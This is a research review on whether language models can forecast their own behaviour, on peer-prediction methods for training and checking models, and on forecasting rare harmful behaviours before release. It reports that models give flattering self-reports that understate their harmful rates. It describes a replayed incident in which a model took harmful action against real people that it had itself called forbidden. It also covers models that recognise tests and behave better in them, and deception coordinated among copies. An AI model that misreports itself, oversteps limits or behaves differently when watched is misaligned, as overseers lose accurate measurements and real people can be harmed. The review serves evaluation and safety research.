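Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned concepts. But he doesn't think these results show a model observing how it processes a question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar distinction about an experiment in which researchers trained randomly chosen preferences into models and asked the models to report them. Because the preferences were random, common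 sense couldn't help in guessing them, and the reports of ordinary models had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with them. But even an accurate report from a trained model could come from a stored fact about itself, learned along with the preferences.

For forecasting, how a model predicts its own behaviour matters less than whether asking it produces a better prediction than asking something else. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets this standard, under which a model's report about itself should be more accurate than another model's guess from the same information.

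### Nine evaluations and twelve models

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) applied that standard to nine evaluations of behaviour. These measured, among other things, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, lies under pressure, or breaks company rules while working as an airline's customer service agent. The paper covered twelve models. Six were small or medium-sized, and the other six were three leading models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each counted once with reasoning and once without.

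Each evaluation measures the rate of a behaviour in several conditions. In the evaluation of abandoning correct answers, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is the share of the model's correct answers in that subject that it abandons. The model predicts its rate in each condition. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

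Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach 1, because the measured rates contain random error. The best correlation it could expect is called the noise ceiling:

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across conditions, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is that of the measurement error. Suppose a model gives up 20% of its correct answers on average, its true rate varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers test 20 answers per subject. The measurement error is then about $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/20} \approx 9$ points, and the ceiling is about 0.75, so a forecaster that scored 0.75 would have no room to improve. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling for each model on each evaluation and left out cases where it fell below 0.71, because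 the noise in those cases is larger than the real differences.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation | Median share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given its rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, given the same rates | 0.28 | 0.34 |
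| The model on itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same items | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Other models on themselves, given the same items, averaged | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cross-model baseline | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Models predicted their own behaviour more accurately when given more information, but asking them specifically about themselves didn't help. When they were shown the exact items, asking about "capable AI agents in general" produced predictions at least as accurate as asking about "you". Given the same record of a model's behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 made more accurate predictions about that model than the model itself did.

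The 0.35 in the table overstates how well other models predict a model's behaviour, because averaging many predictions removes random errors that remain in a single prediction. Comparing single predictions is fairer. Predictions made with the items had an average correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. If the predictions drew on self-knowledge, the gap should have been much wider.

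The cross-model baseline predicts a model's behaviour by averaging the measured behaviour of the other models, without input from the target model. Its score of 0.53 isn't directly comparable with the scores for self-predictions, because it requires running the other models on the same conditions first. Blandfort and Pawar use it mainly to separate behaviour that models share from behaviour specific to one of them. It did extremely well (0.89) at predicting when models would choose an answer they believed was wrong because it earned more points, but failed (−0.09) on the airline agent's rule-breaking, where models differ more. It would presumably also fail on political issues that split models, such as sanctuary cities.

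Self-knowledge would be most valuable in those places, but when models were given the opening of each airline case, their predictions of their own rule-breaking had a correlation of only 0.11 with their behaviour. This is partly because each case unfolds over a long conversation that the model hasn't seen. On other tasks, self-predictions made with the items in view still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour after allowing for the cross-model baseline. This came mainly from yes-or-no decisions about people of different demographic groups and from abandoning correct answers. Some of the correlation may also come from reading the items well.

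The leading models weren't clearly better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare the two groups, self-predictions made with the items had a correlation of 0.36 for the leading models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The leading models predicted the smaller models about as well as they predicted themselves. The comparison is too small to rule out a modest improvement, and it doesn't include models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

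### The flattering bias

Models predicted different rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they weren't simply giving low numbers whenever the question was about them.

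A correlation can't detect a constant bias. A forecast that is 15 points too low in every condition still has a correlation of 1 with the actual rates, but it would mislead anyone who wants the rates themselves. In an evaluation of whether models use forbidden tools under pressure, self-reports were on average 42 points below the measured rates.

A model might have accurate knowledge of its bad behaviour but conceal it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The respondent sees a list of behaviours and says only how many apply, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. The researcher then estimates the rate of the sensitive behaviour by comparing the counts for lists with and without it. In a trial on the six smaller models and four evaluations, the estimated rates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. That points to ignorance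 more than concealment, although a model could also conceal its behaviour by giving false counts.

### Training that moves the target

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own measured behaviour, much as Binder and colleagues had. The models' self-predictions improved, but the training also changed how they behaved.

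Suppose a model abandons 30% of its correct answers, and training teaches it to predict that rate. If the same training lowers the actual rate to 20%, the prediction is ten percentage points too high for the trained model. A second round could teach it to predict 20% but change the actual rate again. The process succeeds only if the model's prediction matches its actual rate after training, and nothing guarantees that it will.

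Models trained on rates for whole conditions got better at predicting such rates but no better at judging individual items, and training on single prompts didn't help them predict rates. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because the computation that produces an answer already contains the properties of that answer, so training can teach the model to report them. On their account, no single computation contains a rate across many situations, so the model can only learn the rate as a fact. This explanation is speculative, but it would explain why Binder and colleagues succeeded in training models to predict the second character of their own answers.

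Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had more success with training. They rewarded three families of open models for correct predictions about themselves and found gains overall, with some transfer to kinds of question left out of the training. For most tasks, the reward was based on the model's behaviour before training, but the final test compared predictions with the trained model's behaviour. The gains therefore held despite any change in behaviour that training caused, though that change was probably small because the method adjusted the models only slightly. Experiments across models suggested that the improvement didn't consistently come from privileged access.

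### Forecasting one's own answers to a given prompt

Zeng and colleagues also built a benchmark of nine kinds of question, in which a model predicts, for example, whether a change to the prompt will alter its answer, how likely it is to answer correctly, or how often its reply will contain a certain feature. Raw scores can be misleading, because if a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. They therefore subtracted the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the model's overall rates. On that measure, models had some skill but not much, and several smaller models were better than the strongest ones at predicting the effect of changed prompts.

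In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a short program and predict how likely the code was to use any of a list of common built-in functions. It said 92%, reasoning that one of these functions was the usual way to solve the problem. That reasoning described what a typical programmer would write, but the model used one of the functions in only one of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but if the true rate were 92%, a result that low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five. Zeng and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

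*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) contains the test closest to contested questions. The researchers generated ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and kept those on which three models' judgments differed. Each model under test reasoned through each dilemma ten times, which gave its split between the two actions. The researchers then asked it to predict, without reasoning, which action it would eventually choose. They also recorded its gut answer, the action it chose when asked to solve the dilemma without reasoning.

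If the prediction came only from the gut answer, the two would be equally far from the reasoned split. Naphade and colleagues measured distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

GPT-5.2's prediction of how its answers would split after reasoning was much closer to the actual split than its gut answer was. The researchers conclude that, before reasoning, the model has access to the decision it would reach by reasoning.

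But this measure penalises overconfidence so heavily that a model can appear to predict well just by hedging. If the reasoned split is 70/30, a gut answer of 99/1 has a divergence of 0.78, while a prediction of 50/50, which contains no information about the dilemma, has a divergence of only 0.08. If GPT-5.2 hedges more when asked to predict than when asked to decide, its predictions will be closer to the reasoned split even if it knows nothing about its later reasoning. The team's analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, is compatible with this. When asked to predict, that model spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which the team interprets as broader consideration. Comparing the predictions with an equal split would show how much of the improvement comes from hedging.

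Naphade and colleagues also found that, on average across four tasks including the dilemmas, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. On the dilemmas, the way the researchers chose the cases may have contributed to this advantage. Where models disagree, a model that predicts its own answer for every model will be right about itself and wrong about those that disagree with it, even if it has no information about how it reasons.

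### What a model's explanations reveal

A model can also reveal its future behaviour indirectly, by explaining an answer it has already given. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help someone else predict what the model will do next. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted its verdict on a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

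$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so its score is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Random variation in the models' answers limits how high any explanation can score, as it does for self-predictions. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%, while the model's explanations scored 36%.

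Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families:

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

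This is good evidence that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model. The result held even when the other model was stronger, and for the Gemma models, which write no reasoning before they answer and so have no private reasoning to draw on. But another model's explanation gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. The other models always came from a different family, so the remainder could also arise because a model is more similar to itself than to them.

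The explanations were least useful on moral questions. The average score was 6% on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active intervention. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Across all subjects, about 6% to 15% of explanations for the models listed led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

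### Where the findings conflict

Some of the dispute is about what "introspection" means, so the two sides could disagree even if they accepted the same measurements. Binder, Mayne, Naphade and their colleagues treat a model's advantage over other models in predicting its own behaviour as evidence of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also requires that the model compute something about its own decision process.

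The positive result on explanations is also compatible with *Strangers to Themselves*. A model explains an answer it has already given, and the predictor sees that answer and applies the explanation to a similar case. Blandfort and Pawar instead asked models to predict rates across many situations in advance. In both studies, most of the useful information was available from other models.

The harder conflict is over whether models with no special training predict themselves better than other models can when they see the exact question. Naphade and colleagues found that they do, while Blandfort and Pawar found an advantage too small to matter. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, but one experiment could test for such an advantage directly. Researchers would ask each model, and a near-copy of it, to predict how the model would split on the dilemmas and how AI agents in general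 would split. Because models disagree on these dilemmas, no single answer about AI agents in general could fit every model. If a model still forecast its own split more accurately than its near-copy did, it would have passed a much stricter test than any so far.

Researchers should ask models what percentage of their own answers will favour each side of a political controversy, then count the answers. No study appears to have done this. It would also be useful to ask how often the models will refuse to answer, because refusals were common on some issues in *MILLSTONE*, and a model that expects to give a balanced answer every time might have no idea how often it will decline.

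### A replayed incident in the United Kingdom

A model can also judge an action correctly when asked about it and then act against that judgment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, documented a case after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against real people unconnected to the test, whom it had described in its reasoning as simulated characters. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

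In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person. From the same summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test.

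With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the action would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still took the action in every run the researchers observed. Adding an explicit instruction not to take the action stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often acted in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the action would hurt real people.

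Järviniemi and colleagues asked the models directly whether the action was harmful and permitted, not whether they would take it, so this isn't strictly a test of self-prediction. But an observer who heard the model call the action harmful and forbidden would expect it to stop, and that forecast would have been wrong every time. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, the gap was clear in three models.

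The replay also can't measure how often such behaviour occurs, because it began at the point where the model was about to act. In the original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though testing this would require details of the training. In the runs where models went ahead, their written reasoning considered whether anyone might be harmed only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. While working on a task, a model may not make a judgment that it can give when asked.

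The newer Claude Opus 5.5 didn't go ahead in these replays. The researchers think it may have improved partly because it more often reasons that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its behaviour there to reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

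## Using predicted answers to check and train models

Researchers who replayed the Mythos 5 incident knew which action was out of bounds, but people who train and test models often lack such a standard. Some questions are too hard for whoever grades the answers, and contested questions have no correct answer. A common substitute is to accept the answer that most models give, or that one model gives in most of its replies to the same question. But respondents who score higher by agreeing have a reason to hide minority opinions. Peer prediction, a family of scoring methods from economics, also compares each respondent's answer with the others' answers but tries to remove that reason. Some versions do this by asking everyone to predict what the others will answer.

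### The Bayesian Truth Serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed the best-known version. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and forecasts what percentage of the group will choose each option. The method scores the answer and the forecast separately, and nobody needs to know which answer is right.

The information score rewards the answer. If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of the group that chose option $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the group's average forecast of that share, everyone who chose $k$ gets

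$$I_k = \log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

The average is a geometric mean, which equals the ordinary average when all the forecasts are the same. The score is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 70% of a group answers "true" to a question and everyone had predicted 50%. With natural logarithms, "true" scores $\log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34$ and "false" scores $\log(0.3/0.5) = -0.51$. If everyone had instead predicted that 80% would answer "true", then "true" would score $\log(0.7/0.8) = -0.13$ and "false" would score $\log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41$, so the majority answer would score lower because it was less common than predicted.

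The prediction score rewards the forecast. For a respondent who forecast the shares $y_k$, it is

$$P = \sum_k \bar{x}_k \log\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

The forecast score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. In the example, a forecast of 50/50 when the real split is 70/30 scores −0.08. Adding the two scores gives 0.25 to each person who answered "true" and −0.59 to each person who answered "false". These totals average to zero over the group.

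Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why rewarding answers that are more common than forecast should make people honest. Their example is a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. To put numbers on it, suppose people who have exaggerated think 60% of the group has done so, and people who haven't think 40% has. An exaggerator expects 60% to answer "yes" but expects the average forecast to be only about 52%, because non-exaggerators will guess lower. Exaggerators therefore expect "yes" to be more common than forecast, and by the same reasoning everyone else expects this of "no". Each person expects to do best by telling the truth, even if they believe their own answer is rare.

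In Bayesian truth serum, "truth" means sincerity. A person who believes something false still expects to score best by reporting that belief. The method therefore suits opinions, and MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects on artistic judgments as well as on medical diagnoses, which can be right or wrong.

In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues used the same comparison to choose a group's answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share, even if only a minority chose it. Suppose 65% of people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predict that 75% will think so. "No" then gets 35% when people predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works here because people who know the right answer also know that many others get it wrong, while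 people who are wrong don't expect much disagreement. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that nobody has to learn the truth later, so the rule could be applied even to the morality of abortion. But the Philadelphia example is no evidence that the rule's answer to that question would be right.

Rewarding people for high scores can change their answers. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. People who could win $25 for a high score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group, and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the experimenters also paid ten cents for every item a person claimed to recognise. The evidence is weaker for attitudes reported on a rating scale, where a preregistered replication found no significant difference between people paid by the score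 and people paid a flat fee.

The proof also makes the strong assumptions that the group is large and that respondents start from the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Weaver and Prelec doubt that people reason this way and note that people who share an opinion often make quite different forecasts.

The method also stops working if the forecasts are too good. If everyone forecasts the split exactly, each answer's share equals its forecast and every answer scores $\log 1 = 0$. The method works only when people with different opinions make different forecasts. A well-informed language model doesn't need to rely much on its own answer to forecast the split, so better forecasters could make this score less informative.

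### Training a model with the score

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train language models not to change their answers to suit the user. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, health and world capitals, and added a user's opinion to each. A small open model, SmolLM3-3B, wrote 64 replies to each question, which served as the group of respondents. Each reply contained an answer and a forecast of how many people would answer "true". Training made replies with above-average Bayesian Truth Serum scores more likely, without using the correct answers.

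The score should discourage flattery because an honest reply contains evidence about the other replies. If the model's reasoning leads to "true" once, it will probably lead there again, so honest answers tend to be more common than the group collectively predicted. A reply that only repeats the user's opinion contains no such evidence. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that, in a large group with the best possible forecasts, honest replies score higher on average than flattering ones, but they didn't prove that training would reduce flattery. A group that reversed every answer would score as well as an honest group, so the method relies on the model being mostly honest at the start.

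In a test on 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the user's opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The researchers also tried parts of the score, a reward for correct answers and other peer-prediction methods:

| Reward during training | Change in answer flips | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 points | +13 points |
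| Information score only | +24 points | −29 points |
| Prediction score only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Correct answers | −18 points | +17 points |
| Peer Truth Serum, with no forecasts | −15 points | +14 points |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 points | −13 points |

Without the prediction score, training produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every question, with an accuracy of about 50%. The information score can rise because an answer becomes more common or because its forecast falls, and only the prediction score keeps the forecasts accurate. When the prompt also asked for a forecast, this failure looked like a large reduction in flattery, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it to please the user.

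The other rows make it harder to say why the method works. The prediction score doesn't depend on the model's answer, so there is no theoretical reason for it to reduce flattery by itself, yet it did. Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for agreement on an answer that has been rare so far, worked about as well as the full score without asking for any forecasts. The robust version has stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups, but it failed. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that rewarding rarer answers more is what matters. With one training run per row and 100 test questions, differences of a few points mean little, but these results are a reason to doubt that forecasting is essential. They also fit with Lehmann's (2024) review of such methods, which suggested that simple ones may be easier to test and apply.

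Another problem is that the prompt asked what percentage of *people* would answer "true", but the score compared the forecast with the model's own 64 replies. Comparisons of models' opinions with survey results have shown that people's answers and a model's can differ widely. Mytsyk and colleagues treat one as a stand-in for the other and didn't test how well this works.

Results on other models were weaker. Of the five tested, only SmolLM3 and Phi-3 clearly flipped their answers less often on the true-or-false questions, though some of the others had less room to improve. Phi-3's training had collapsed, and the researchers then chose which version to use by hand, using the correct answers. In conversations where a user kept pushing back, all five models held their positions longer on average, and the gain was clear for three. Part of that test used debate topics, but it measured only whether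 the model repeated its first answer, so a model that always answered "true" would also score well.

The training also used about 80 times as much computing as the label-based alternatives, one of which reduced flips to 1%. A developer with an answer key is better off using it. If there is no answer key, the method can make a model keep to its own view, but it will do so even if that view is wrong.

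### Answers that help predict other answers

Another approach uses each respondent's answer to predict what others will answer, instead of asking the respondent for a forecast. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed it for product reviews and similar ratings. Reviewers earn more if their review leads to a better prediction of what another reviewer will report.

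Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted this to language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question at length. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant that supplied the clue, $s$, is scored on how much it helped predict the target answer, $t$:

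$$S = \log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

If the clue raises the probability of the target answer from 20% to 40%, it earns $\log 2 = 0.69$, and if it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, it loses 0.69. The final score is the average over all pairs of participants. The idea is that someone who understands a hard problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, while someone who doesn't understand it is little help in predicting an expert's answer.

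The main theorem assumes that all the models share a prior, meaning the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, so no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. Qiu and colleagues recognise that real models don't share a prior. A second theorem lets priors vary and finds that honesty is still approximately best if there are enough participants and experts. Their condition is

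$$\min(m, n) \geq 16\,c\,\log\left(c + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right), \qquad c = \frac{I_0 + L_0}{\epsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of participants and $m$ the number of experts. $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, $L_0$ limits how far the priors differ, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is the most a liar could gain, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With four possible answers, $I_0 = L_0 = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition requires almost 1,500 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. Smaller groups may work well, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

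In that experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

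A weak expert can be an advantage because it depends on the clue, so the difference between honest and deceptive clues shows more clearly in its predictions. A clue barely changes the predictions of a strong expert that already knows the answer. Ordinary judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

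The scores are much less reliable for single answers than for averages. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models used.

Peer prediction can also fail when liars aren't a minority. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once two or more of the four participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert. It also worked in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, so the scores don't simply reward being close to the majority. But the theorems only show that a model can't gain by lying alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave coordinated lying as an open problem.

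The most relevant finding for opinion questions is that the correlation between average scores and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models share fewer prior beliefs outside science. If so, the method should be weakest on contested questions, where people and models disagree most about what counts as a reason.

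### Agreement as a check

A simpler check is to ask several models the same question and trust the answer they agree on. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. One method was to take the most common of the 12 answers, and another was to take the answer favoured by a panel of models from different companies, after each model had solved the problem independently.

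| Test | Most common of 12 answers | Panel's choice | Accuracy when the panel was unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 56.7% | 100% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.2% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 33.3% | 35.9% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 43.8% | 46.2% | 70.2% |

The panel was especially useful on AIME, though that test has only 30 problems. On MATH-500, it matched or beat four models trained to judge mathematical solutions. But nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers to graduate-level science questions were wrong.

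That seems hard to square with the finding of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that polling models doesn't reveal the truth. Liu's formula for unanimous mistakes helps explain the difference. Let $a$ be the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, and $s$ the probability that a model that is wrong gives one particular tempting answer. The chance that all $M$ models give the same wrong answer is

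$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.16% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, close to the 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different families, this rises to 7%. The correlation does limited damage in mathematics, because a question has many possible wrong answers. If $s$ is 0.5, all four models give the same wrong answer on only 0.4% of questions. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so $s$ is 1 and the figure stays at 7%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, where shared errors have the greatest possible effect.

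Agreement among models is good evidence that an answer is correct when wrong answers would tend to differ, as in mathematics. This evidence is much weaker when there are few options or when models have learned the same misconception. Liu found that some unanimous errors on science questions came from a shared habit, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use.

The exact figures for science may be unreliable, because an accuracy of about a third on GPQA, which has four options per question, is not far above guessing and much lower than these models usually achieve. Something in the set-up may have lowered the scores. Marking errors, if there were any, would also make correct unanimous answers look like shared mistakes.

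### Forecasting behaviour before release

Developers also need to predict what a model will do after release. Models' reports about themselves are unreliable, and a small test can miss a behaviour that appears once in a hundred thousand conversations. A popular model has far more conversations than that, so some users will probably encounter the behaviour.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each test question comes to producing a rare behaviour. A question that gets a refusal ten times in a row may still have a small chance of getting a harmful reply on the next attempt. The paper estimates this chance, $p$, for every question in a small test and looks at how the highest values grow as the test gets larger. In theory, $-\log(-\log p)$ for the riskiest question in a set rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number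 of questions. The paper fits this line to the ten riskiest questions and extends it to larger sets.

Suppose the riskiest question in a hundred has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one in 1,000 chance. For these chances, $-\log p$ is 9.2 and 6.9, so making the set ten times larger multiplies the value by 0.75. Repeating that step twice gives 3.9 for the riskiest question in 100,000, so a developer could learn that its chance is about 2% without seeing a harmful reply.

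Small risks can also add up. If 100,000 questions each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also wrote 100,000 instructions giving a model different jobs and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05. These results are useful, but the tests covered at most 100,000 items, and multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

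In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) studied a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a second program to use the activations from a prompt to predict the average activations during the answer, before the model had written any of it. They used 500,000 prompts from real conversations and sampled four answers to each from the open model Qwen3.5-9B.

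The best version explained 88% of the variation in average activations on new prompts of the same kind, 76% on a collection of prompts known to cause strange behaviour, and 72% on a test of following instructions. Other versions also predicted how much repeated answers would vary. They ranked prompts by this variation fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.83, but overestimated its size by 30% to 50%.

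Predicted activations helped a simple classifier judge whether an answer would show behaviours such as deception or encouraging self-harm. In all four groups of behaviours, it did better than a classifier that used only the prompt's activations, though some of the gains were small. GPT-6 Luna labelled the answers, and few of its labels were checked against human judgments.

When an older model, Qwen2.5, processed the prompt in place of the target model, its activations predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as the target models' own activations did. Much of what can be predicted about an answer therefore seems to come from the prompt and from features that models share. This agrees with the finding that a model is little better than other models at predicting its own answers.

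### When a model suspects a test

Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real questions come from the same source. That assumption fails if a model can tell them apart and behaves better in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, recognises 90% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. The measured rate will be one in 10,000, ten times too low. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero, and extrapolating from the results will predict only harmless behaviour.

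In the replay of the UK incident, researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of a comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. A developer can make such recognition less likely by testing on past user requests or during a limited release, both of which Jones and colleagues recommend for making tests representative. They also suggest tracking the highest measured risk while a model is in use. Using real conversations, as He and Jiralerspong do, also helps, though their classifier's training examples of bad behaviour came from a special collection of prompts, which a model might treat differently.

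Comparing a model with its own copies can't rule out that it behaves differently when tested, because copies that recognise a test can all change their behaviour in the same way without communicating. In peer prediction, this would look like the coordinated deception that the theorems don't cover. Using models from different companies should help, as long as they don't all react to tests in the same way.

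### Questions with no truth to recover

On a contested question, agreement between models only describes their opinions. All five models in *MILLSTONE* answered that AI is good for society, but this gives the public no reason to change its mind. The surprisingly popular rule doesn't identify a correct answer here either, because no better-informed group of respondents knows a fact that everyone else has missed. The rule can still be used to find opinions that are more common than people think. If 45% of a town supports a new housing development but the average forecast is 30%, people have a misunderstanding that may be worth correcting, whether or not the development is a good idea.

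Peer prediction might give an unusual opinion a low score, because an argument from a small minority may do little to help predict what everyone else will write, even if it is sincere and well reasoned. Qiu and colleagues used questions with answer keys, so they couldn't test this. A fair test would give models known positions on political questions, tell some of them to argue for the opposite side, and check whether sincere minorities still score better than insincere majorities.

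The Bayesian Truth Serum should carry over better to contested questions, because Prelec designed it for opinions. But using it for training could change the opinions it is supposed to reveal. Suppose 60% of a model's replies favour gun control, but the model predicts 50%. Replies in favour score $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ and the others score −0.22, so training makes support more common. This could continue until the predictions catch up, and by then a slight preference may have become a firm position. That helps on a factual question if the model already leans toward the truth, but on gun control it would remove a real division in the model's answers for no good reason. Mytsyk and colleagues didn't use contested questions, so a developer who tried this would need to measure the answer distribution before and after training.

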